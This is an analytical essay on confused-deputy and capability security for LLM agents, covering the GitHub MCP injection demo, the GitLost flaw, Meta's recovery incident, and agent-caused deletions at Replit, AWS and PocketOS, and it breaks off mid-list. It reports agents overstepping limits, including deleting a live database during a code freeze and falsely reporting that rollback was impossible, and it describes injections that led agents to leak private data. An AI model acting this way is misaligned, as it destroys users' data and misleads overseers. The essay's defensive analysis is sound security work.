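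The idea of capabilities was already a decade old at the time of the incident. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's history of capability systems, traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT designed the core of an operating system for a computer shared by many programs. Each running program had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a section of memory, and specified what the program could do with it. The program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not refer to anything that was not on the list.

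Dennis and Van Horn's design could have prevented the failure of Hardy's compiler. It included "protected procedures", which ran with their own list of capabilities plus one that the caller passed. A compiler built this way would have had a capability for STAT on its own list and received one for the debugging file from the customer. MIT students used the first system based on the design until the mid-1970s. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the incident, but the loss of the billing file convinced him they were necessary. He later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, and reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalents based on access lists.

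Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* why access lists make confused deputies possible. An access list is stored with a file and records which users may do what with it. A program therefore needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name, which anyone can supply. A capability combines the reference and the permission, so the two cannot come from different parties.

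Miller and colleagues also explain why removing ambient authority is not enough. A program that has a separate key for each file but tries all its keys until one works can still open BILL for a customer who merely names it. Even a program with capabilities has to use each one for its intended purpose. A badly written compiler could use its own capability for STAT to write the debugging output there. Tymshare could look for such a mistake by reading the compiler's code.

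### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

A program that delegates work to another program must also delegate some authority. It can limit the risk by attenuation, which means passing on less authority than it has. Dennis and Van Horn's system let a program start a subordinate with an empty capability list and copy selected capabilities to it, with reduced rights if necessary. They intended this for debugging, because a faulty program cannot destroy files it cannot access. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) gives a modern example, in which a program with full file system access passes on a wrapper that can only read one folder.

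Critics have objected that whoever holds a capability can give it to anyone. Miller and colleagues answer that this is true of keys, but not of most real capability systems. In those systems, Alice can give Bob access to a file only if she has access to the file and a capability for contacting Bob. A system designer can prevent the transfer by never connecting Alice and Bob. Miller and colleagues therefore consider keys and tickets misleading analogies for capabilities.

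Alice can revoke Bob's access to a file, which answers another objection, that nobody can take a capability back. She gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the file, and keeps control of the forwarder herself. When she switches it off, Bob's capability stops working, and so do any copies he has passed to others.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, applied these operations to LLM agents that delegate work to each other. Their monitor runs outside the model and checks every action that moves data. Each agent has a grant that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many more levels of delegation it may start. An agent can create a grant for another agent only if:

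- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's.

For example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a second agent, which receives permission to transform the text and send it to the user. If a clause hidden in the contract causes the formatting agent to try to send the text to an outside server, the monitor blocks the transfer because that server is not among the agent's permitted destinations. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the grants of all the agents below, including any that have not started.

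The researchers built 45 attacks on five office tasks. Two open models proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. The models offered almost no protection, so this is good evidence that the monitor works independently of them. In a separate experiment with 90 longer conversations, the monitor reduced the leak rate from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

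### The salary database

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for a confused deputy. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, in which (a, b) means that a may access b. An agent that accesses a target for a user is a confused deputy if:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In words, the user has no right to the target, but the agent has. Suppose an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries:

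1. The employee has logged in, so the system knows who is making the request.
2. The employee may not open the HR database, so (employee, HR database) is not in R.
3. The agent may open it because it also does administrative work, so (agent, HR database) is in R.
4. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the employee sees salaries that the database would have refused to show them directly.

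The attack does not require hidden text or a false identity. The established fix is to run the query with the employee's permissions, so that the database rejects it. The shop's fixed query works the same way, taking the customer's ID from the login. The fix does not depend on the model, because ordinary code supplies the identity.

Now suppose an HR manager, who is allowed to see salaries, asks the agent to summarize a job application. The applicant has hidden text in the application that makes the agent look up salaries and include them in a reply. The pair (manager, HR database) is in R, so the formal condition does not apply, and running the query with the manager's permissions would not stop the attack. The condition would apply if the applicant counted as the user, because the applicant has no right to the salaries. But the software would first have to know that the applicant's text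 had caused the query.

Siu and colleagues classify this second kind of case as indirect prompt injection, in which text from an unauthenticated source causes an action that does not serve the user's task. Their definition relies on a function that identifies which text the model followed, and they acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it. They also prohibit sending data to anyone not permitted to receive it, which would rule out the reply to the applicant if the software could trace the salaries through the model's text.

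It is also hard to decide what serves the user's task. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe's website makes the agent pay with a particular one of the user's cards. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. Yet their general formula accepts an outsider's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would accept the choice of card. They need that exception so that a recipe can set the oven temperature. A recipe may properly determine some of the agent's choices but not others, and testing whether an action serves the task does not distinguish between them.

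*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The record of authority is enough to refuse the employee's request for salaries. Stopping the applicant also requires the record of content sources, because every transfer of authority from the manager to the agent was legitimate.

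### The NCSC's case for an "inherently confusable deputy"

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses "confused deputy" in a broader sense that also covers the applicant's attack. In his December 2025 post, he recommends treating prompt injection as an attack on a confused deputy rather than as code injection.

He argues that engineers can fix SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows because the systems involved process instructions and data differently. To prevent buffer overflows, for example, some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the distinction.

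An LLM's prompt contains no such difference to enforce. A classical confused deputy can be repaired, as Hardy's compiler was. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks repairs can reduce the risk but not remove it.

A developer should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use the model's tools, and ask what the worst outcome would be if that person had direct access to them. David C favors a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM's privileges drop to the level of any party whose information it is processing. The HR agent would have only the applicant's privileges while reading the job application, so it could not open the salary database. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author conceded it would severely limit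 what agents can do. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

Past attempts to fix the model support his pessimism. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which attackers who adapted to the defense beat most of twelve published defenses more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of those defenses. The review also cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding tasks. Training made a single attempt unlikely to work, with a 4.7% success rate, but did little against persistent attackers, who succeeded 63.0% of the time when allowed a hundred attempts.

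### Whether the missing boundary is fundamental

Several researchers still group prompt injection with the older flaws. Singh and colleagues map it to both classical instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks. Narisetty and colleagues place it in one family with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, because in all of them control and data share a channel. But they agree with David C about the fix. Parameterized queries work because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so they conclude that developers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

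*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) supports the NCSC's warning for a different reason. SQL injection usually affects only the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application's tools can reach. This difference in damage is important, but it comes from the application's permissions, which its developer can reduce, so it does not show that a model is harder to repair than a database.

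David C's argument concerns current models, and a different design might weaken it. Models convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same whether the token appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings. Models modified this way separated the two better, even without special safety training, and developers can add the change to an existing model without repeating its initial training. The lack of a built-in distinction is therefore a design choice. But ASIDE only improves the separation, whereas a parameterized query guarantees that a value will not run as a command.

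*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data. The theorem supports David C for the usual design but does not rule out designs like ASIDE. The main result concerns the model's internal representations, and connecting it to the model's behavior requires further assumptions.

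*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, such as the user or a tool. Models do represent this, but they can misattribute injected text to a more trusted speaker, and the text then gains that speaker's influence. It is therefore too strong to say that a model makes no distinction between speakers, but the distinction cannot serve as a security boundary because an outsider can imitate a trusted speaker.

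MITRE, which defines weaknesses by behavior, gives the distinction between control and data less weight than David C does. It observes that many reported AI vulnerabilities are common software weaknesses. Each view is more useful in one of the two salary cases. MITRE's view fits the case in which the employee asks for salaries well, because the system fails to check the employee's permission. A program without an LLM could make the same mistake, and it makes no difference whether the request counts as control or data.

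In the manager's case, every permission check succeeds, but the model follows part of the application as an instruction when all of it was supposed to be data. A developer who sees only insecure behavior might look for a missing check and never find one. David C's distinction is the better guide here because it explains why the usual repair is unavailable.

MITRE's caution is still justified, because separating instructions from data would not make agents safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent passes to a tool even if the agent follows no outside instructions. Suppose the manager asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains a fraudster's account number. The agent follows only the manager's instruction and treats the number purely as data, but the money still goes to the fraudster.

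*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. HR may send an employee's salary to the payroll office but not to a job applicant. Labeling the salary as data does not determine which of them should receive it.

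David C refers readers to CWE-441, MITRE's entry on unintended proxies, for the classical confused deputy. MITRE's April 2026 view of AI weaknesses omits this entry but includes server-side request forgery, the flaw in EchoLeak's Teams relay. An analyst who searches only that view could miss the entry closest to Hardy's case.

### When a model has to choose the reference

Hardy's customer supplied an exact file name, but an agent's user writes a sentence, and someone or something has to work out which file, person or account it refers to. How much the remedy helps depends on who or what makes that choice and whether the model has read untrusted text by then. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's offer and save the summary.

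| How the agent gets the reference | What hostile text in the offer can affect | What capabilities protect |
|---|---|---|
| The employee selects a file, and the program passes only that capability | The summary's content | Every other file |
| The model chooses a folder from the employee's sentence before it reads the offer, and the program then removes access to the others | The summary's content | Every other folder, though the model may have misunderstood the employee |
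| The model reads the offer and then chooses from all the employee's folders | The summary's content and its location | Only folders the employee did not make available |

If the employee selects the file, Hardy's remedy works as well as it did for the compiler. A file-selection window can act like the launcher in UT Austin's example, because the employee's choice identifies the file and gives the agent access to it. The offer may still make the summary misleading, but it cannot cause the agent to overwrite another file.

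Choosing an agent's permissions before it reads untrusted text also keeps whoever supplied the text from influencing the choice. In Semgrep's example, an agent asks for permission to read the first-quarter reports and then finds a hostile instruction in one of them to delete files. The server refuses the deletion because the agent has no capability for it. This protection would fail if the agent could later get permission to delete just by asking, since the hostile text could prompt that request too. Someone other than the model would have to approve any additional permissions.

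Tran-Truong and colleagues leave this decision to a trusted component, which creates the first grant from a template. In a deployed system, the component could also use the organization's rules and the user's confirmation. The monitor keeps agents within the grant, but it does not infer the user's intentions from free text or correct a grant that is too broad. The researchers' guarantees therefore do not cover the step from sentence to reference.

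The deputy problem returns when the model reads the offer before choosing a folder. Hardy's programmers knew which authority each part of the compiler should use but could not express it. Capabilities would have let them do so. A model with a capability for each folder can specify any of them exactly, but the offer may lead it to choose the wrong one. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a similar difference between a traditional deputy, which is confused about whom it serves, and an LLM agent, which is confused about what that person intended. Miller and colleagues require a program to use each capability for its intended purpose, which is hard to ensure when a stranger's text can influence the choice.

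Developers also have to keep the capability itself out of the prompt. Some older systems represented capabilities as strings of bits that a program could copy like any other data. If an agent's prompt contained such a string, hostile text could make the model include it in an answer, and anyone who received the answer could use the capability. In a safer design, suggested by Dennis and Van Horn's lists, the model receives only a label such as "folder 2", and ordinary code looks up the real reference and checks that the agent may use it.

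Capabilities control where an agent can send data, but not necessarily what it sends there. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor which ignores the content and amount of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, an agent that needs to post code reviews where outsiders can read them could include details of an unpublished vulnerability in a review. The researchers recommend also checking the content and deciding explicitly which confidential data the agent may release.

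An agent that answers a supplier's email has to write to the supplier, often after reading confidential files about the same project. A capability can ensure that the reply goes to no one else, but the supplier will still receive whatever the model puts in it, which may include information from those files. Hardy's compiler did not have this problem, because the customer who received the debugging output had also supplied the program it described.

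## Agents that used their permissions for an outsider

In 2025 researchers showed that an agent connected to GitHub could, like Hardy's compiler, use its owner's authority for a stranger. In 2026 attackers got into other people's Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Commentators have called both cases confused deputies, but they involve different faults that need different fixes.

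### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. An agent can work with these repositories through the GitHub MCP server, a connector that turns a model's tool calls into requests to GitHub. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The user gives the connector an access token, a string that is used in place of a password and carries a set of permissions.

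Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, tested this arrangement on demonstration repositories. Their *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an account with one public repository and several private ones, connected to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application running Claude 4 Opus. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and one issue contained an indirect prompt injection. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the injection and copied material from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The material included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

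The agent's actions show that its token allowed it at least to read issues, read private repositories and open pull requests in a public one. Looking at public issues required only the first of these permissions. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the connector works through the user's account.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow". Leaving the prompts on may not help much either. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that confirmation protects only users who check the details every time, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls.

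### A narrower token and the objections to it

Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability. It attributed the problem to the design of the agent system rather than the connector's code, and argued that GitHub could not fix it with server-side changes alone. It recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, allowing only one repository per session, and monitoring agents' tool calls. The company sells software that enforces such rules.

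flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* replied that there was no vulnerability, only a badly configured token. GitHub had offered fine-grained tokens for years, and a user could limit one to chosen repositories. This is correct for the demonstration. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent would have had nothing private to publish.

In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. He said people issue them because they want a general agent that they don't have to unlock for each repository. Another participant could imagine a user facing 20 to 30 separate permissions, giving up and creating a token with access to everything, and a third said they had done this. These are anecdotes, but they explain why a known remedy goes unused, because choosing a narrow token takes effort and the user has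 to choose again when the task changes.

GitHub responded with several new safeguards, although akhilesharora found no direct reply to the disclosure and no CVE record (*Exfil through an approved tool*). In August 2025 it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access credentials, and blocking any it found by default (GitHub, 2025). It warned that scanning would not stop leaks of other data and advised users to keep giving tokens only the permissions they need. The scanner would probably have let the demonstration's pull request through, because a salary is not a credential.

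In December 2025 GitHub (2025) added the option to load individual tools instead of whole groups. It also began removing text invisible to human readers from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. A new lockdown mode, which users have to switch on, keeps the model from receiving content in public repositories written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code directly).

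The table compares the remedies. Its middle column follows from how each one works, not from tests.

| Remedy | Effect on the 2025 demonstration | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the public repository only | Stops it | A different token for other work |
| One repository per session | Stops it | No tasks that span repositories |
| Scanning for secrets | Misses the salary and the travel plan | Little |
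| Removing invisible text | Misses instructions in plain view | Little |
| Lockdown mode | Stops it, because the stranger lacks push access | No bug reports from outsiders |
| Confirming each tool call | Stops it if the owner notices the private material | Constant attention |

The lockdown mode safeguard had its own permission fault. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) records that when several people shared one connector over the web, the connector used the first user's credentials to run the mode's access checks for all of them. The fault was in ordinary code and did not require prompt injection.

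The same kind of leak recurred in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, disclosed the flaw in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent could read an organization's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. A stranger's issue led it to publish a file from a private repository in a comment that no person had to approve. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them. The agent had the same combination of permissions as in the case a year earlier, but an organization had now configured them in advance for every incoming issue of a certain kind.

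### Meta's account-recovery tool

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act on requests as well as answer questions (Meta, 2026). Its listed functions included resetting passwords. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

On June 5 Meta notified Nebraska's attorney general that outsiders had used an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset other people's Instagram passwords. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a locked-out user could ask the tool to email a reset link. The system should have refused if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the link to the new address anyway. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

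The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach from April 17. Meta discovered it on May 31. Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 users an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners, and the same probably applies to the total. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta does not know what personal information, if any, the intruders viewed, though they could have read direct messages.

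Meta switched off the tool on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required a security check on the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

Meta wrote that the tool itself "functioned as intended". The company has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its AI assistant, but the planned repair fits that explanation. If that explanation is accurate, a plain web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links, and the model's compliance made no difference because it was never meant to reject unknown addresses.

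### Three faults with different repairs

A token with more permissions than the task needs (CWE-250), a missing authorization check (CWE-862) and a confused deputy (CWE-441) can each give an outsider something they should not have. MITRE lists them as separate weaknesses. A confused deputy is a program that acts as an unintended go-between because it does not preserve the original source of a request.

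| Fault | GitHub demonstration | Meta incident |
|---|---|---|
| Token or permission broader than the task (CWE-250) | Present: reading public issues did not require access to private repositories | Not established: sending reset links was the tool's job |
| Missing authorization check (CWE-862) | Absent: GitHub checked the token, and the owner was entitled to everything the agent opened | Present: the system did not properly verify the requester's link to the account |
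| Confused deputy (CWE-441) | Present in the broad sense: the agent used the owner's authority for a stranger whose text it had read | Present in the strict sense: the requester had no right to the account, and the system did |

Siu and colleagues' formal condition covers the Meta incident but not the GitHub demonstration, because the owner who made the request had every permission involved. The demonstration resembles the case of the HR manager and the job application.

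The choice of entry affects the repair. Another authorization check at GitHub would have looked up the owner's rights and approved the request again. At Meta, narrowing the tool's permissions would not have helped if the tool could still send reset links to any address.

CWE-862 fits Meta's fault exactly only if the system never checked the address. If it checked and got the wrong result, the exact match would be CWE-863, incorrect authorization. Meta's statement that the system "did not properly verify" the address allows either reading. CWE-640, weak password-recovery mechanisms, fits in both cases and applies whether or not an LLM is involved.

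### Checks that staff made by judgment

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, published in June 2026, uses the Meta incident to argue that organizations left much of their authorization out of software because they relied on the discretion of the employee who handled the request. An agent in that employee's place carries out every permitted operation, but the systems behind it still depend on somebody having used judgment. In this view, a support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused.

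The Meta incident is weak evidence for the argument about unwritten judgment. Software routinely compares an email address with the one on file, and Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that it had intended software to do so here. Stack Overflow itself reports that a separate part of the system was supposed to verify the address. Yet its sketch of the faulty code contains no check at all, which fits the argument better than Meta's account does.

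It is also unclear how much human judgment the assistant replaced. Krebs on Security quotes another security blog that describes Instagram account recovery as weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that outsiders can also deceive people who handle such requests. Meta's launch post described an AI system that had prevented an account takeover by combining signs that each look harmless to a human reviewer. That example comes from Meta's own publicity, but it is at least as plausible as the assumption that a human support worker would have noticed the deception.

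The scale also supports the argument. About 460 accounts a day were affected on average over the six weeks, and employees handling that many requests might have started to talk about them, even if each one had seemed convincing. But software can also detect repeated patterns, and Stack Overflow recommends recording who requested each action, in which session and with what prompt, to make them visible.

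The GitHub demonstration fits the claim better, although Stack Overflow does not discuss it. A programmer who read a stranger's request for private information would not have published their own salary. GitHub had no rule against this and no reason to write one, since owners may copy text from their private repositories into their public ones. The owner's judgment was the only control, and it disappeared when the agent began to read and write on the owner's behalf.

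Stack Overflow's proposed code blocks changes to a recovery address unless the user's authenticated session shows that they own the account. This is right for someone who is already logged in, but a person who needs account recovery usually has no such session. Meta's intended check avoids this problem by sending the link to the address on file, so the user proves ownership through access to that mailbox.

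Even a correct comparison doesn't help owners who have lost both their password and their old mailbox. They need some other proof of identity, and a person or a program has to decide whether it is good enough. Stack Overflow would require human approval or a fixed rule for account recovery. Human approval again depends on judgment, and an impostor's story might convince the reviewer.

### An experiment with four safeguards

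The demonstration and the Meta incident are single cases. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Hardik Goel of Microsoft tested under controlled conditions how often an agent exceeded its task. He studied agents that run on cloud servers and inherit the server's passwords, network access and system privileges. He argues that many of their risks come from this ambient authority and from overly powerful tools, not from new kinds of vulnerability.

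Goel gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline (an automated series of steps that tests or installs software). He ran each of four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one, for a total of 80 runs. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need or reading a secret.

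| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell although file tools would do | A list of permitted tools | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 |
| The agent follows instructions planted in a repository file | A filter on the file's content | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| The agent reads secrets from its server's settings | Removing the secrets | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
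| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check on the script | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |

Ten runs is a small sample. A safeguard that failed a quarter of the time would still produce ten safe runs out of ten about one time in 18, and the fall from nine unsafe runs to five could be due to chance. The result for removing the secrets is more convincing than its sample size suggests, because an agent can't read passwords that have been removed.

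The count of unsafe runs also mixes different degrees of harm. In one scenario, a run counted as unsafe if the agent used the shell unnecessarily, but no secret leaked even without the safeguard. In the other three scenarios, every unsafe run leaked a secret.

Goel's broader claim about where the risks come from goes beyond this evidence. His study assumes that the servers and other software work correctly, and he wrote the scenarios to illustrate categories he had already defined. So it could not have shown that ordinary bugs matter more, as one did at Meta. It does show that removing unneeded authority can do little harm to an agent's performance. The agent completed every task without the secrets, and the policy check shortened the runs because the agent spent less time trying out tools.

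A list of permissions can also fail to show how much an agent can do. Goel describes an agent in a well-isolated container that is allowed to start a company's pipeline. The pipeline may hold the passwords for the live system, so anyone who can influence the agent may be able to change that system, even though the permission looks narrow. A developer who applies least privilege therefore has to examine what each tool can trigger as well as what it can do directly.

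Filtering the planted instructions was the least effective safeguard and by far the slowest, adding about 54 minutes to the measured time. Goel says it was weak because hostile instructions are hard to tell from legitimate text when the agent needs that text for its task.

### Tasks that need private data and a stranger's text

Suppose a company maintains a public code library and uses it in a private product. A stranger reports a bug in the library. A programmer at the company asks an agent to find out whether the product has the same bug and to answer the report. The agent has to read the stranger's text, read the private code and post a public reply.

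A token scoped exactly to this task covers both repositories, so CWE-250 no longer applies and every authorization check succeeds. The one-repository rule would prevent the task, and lockdown mode would hide the report. The remaining problem is a confused deputy in the broad sense, because the report can influence how the agent uses permissions it needs. The task requires all three conditions behind such leaks, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

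*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a finer filter for Agentic Workflows. The filter ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the repository, has endorsed it. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, and text from strangers ranks near the bottom. Each workflow sets the lowest rank its agent may see and the repositories it may open. A maintainer can read a stranger's report and raise its rank with a label, which lets the agent work on it without letting in text from every other stranger. This step brings back human judgment, and a maintainer may still overlook a well-disguised instruction.

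The design rests on information flow control, which attaches labels to data and enforces rules about where the data may go. In GitHub's version, secrecy labels are sets of tags that record which private repository data came from. For secrecy, the rules are:

- The agent may read a resource only if secrecy(resource) ⊆ secrecy(agent).
- The agent may write to a resource only if secrecy(agent) ⊆ secrecy(resource).

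To read the product's code, the agent must carry the secrecy tag "product". It can then write only to repositories that also have that tag. The public repository has no secrecy tags, so ordinary code blocks the reply. The stranger's text cannot change this result, because the model is not involved in the comparison. However, the system described in GitHub Next's post tracked secrecy labels but did not yet enforce them, and the group acknowledged that its filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

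Enforcing the rule would have stopped both the 2025 demonstration and GitLost. It would also block the programmer's honest answer to the bug report, even if that answer said only that the product was unaffected. A person or trusted program therefore has to decide which information may leave. The agent could draft the reply privately, and the programmer could read it before posting it. Making one careful decision before anything becomes public is easier to sustain than confirming every tool call. However, the programmer still has to recognize any private detail in the draft.

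A participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed applying the same restriction to whole sessions, so that once an agent has read private data, no tool may write to a public channel. Another replied to a similar proposal that stopping private data from leaving would not make it safe, because an agent under a stranger's influence could still alter or delete it.

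## Destructive actions with no attacker

An AI agent can also delete data or cause other damage with no attacker involved, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases. Cyera has a commercial interest because it sells data-security software, and a count of cases doesn't give a rate. The cases are still useful for judging OWASP's Excessive Agency category. Hostile text can't explain them, so the relevant questions are what the agent was able to do and whether anyone could stop it.

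### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

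Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit's platform offered no way to enforce one. The agent had direct access to the live data because the application used a single database for testing and live use, though Lemkin had assumed there were two.

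The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent wrote this after Lemkin asked for reasons, so it is not a record of what caused the deletion. The agent may have given the false answer about recovery because, as SaaStr notes, it could not read Replit's documentation on backups.

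Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would provide an enforceable freeze.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now access live data only through a read-only copy. The page also explains how to recognize older applications whose development and live versions share a database, so some applications may still lack this protection.

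### Thirteen hours at Amazon Web Services

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report.

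The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers could make them without that approval.

Amazon disputes the report. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It blames a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

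Amazon did not explain in its statement how it restored the service. After the incident, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and, according to The Decoder, trained its staff.

### User error or AI error

Amazon and the Financial Times's sources both accept that an AI tool was involved in the interruption and that the tool could do more than it should have been able to. They disagree about which of the two caused it.

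Amazon's case is strongest on the repair. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro, as well as a script or an engineer typing the command. CWE-250, MITRE's entry on unnecessary privileges, already describes this kind of excess permission. Peer review is also an established safeguard that works whether or not the engineer uses an agent.

The employees' case is that using an agent made the deletion more likely. An engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but might never have considered it. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were foreseeable. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Settling this would require comparing engineers working with and without agents under the same permissions,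 and neither side offers such a comparison.

"User error" is a poor name for what Amazon itself describes. If someone misconfigured a role, the company's access controls were wrong, not just the way one engineer used them. The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with a simple user error, but they fit a failure of access control because they limit what any one engineer can do alone.

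Amazon also said that autonomy was not the problem because Kiro asks for authorization by default. Public accounts do not establish whether Kiro asked in this case, but the default did not prevent the destructive action either way. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, approval failed as a safeguard; if someone had configured it not to ask, it had the autonomy to act alone.

Both sides' accounts are hard to check. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use it weekly. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous. Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

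The argument resumed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI, and that the cause was a user error, which its systems had failed to contain. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a crash to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice, limiting the agent's permissions would not have helped.

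### PocketOS and a token made for another purpose

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the cloud provider described it publicly. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, and the provider was Railway. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane:

1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it met a mismatch between login credentials.
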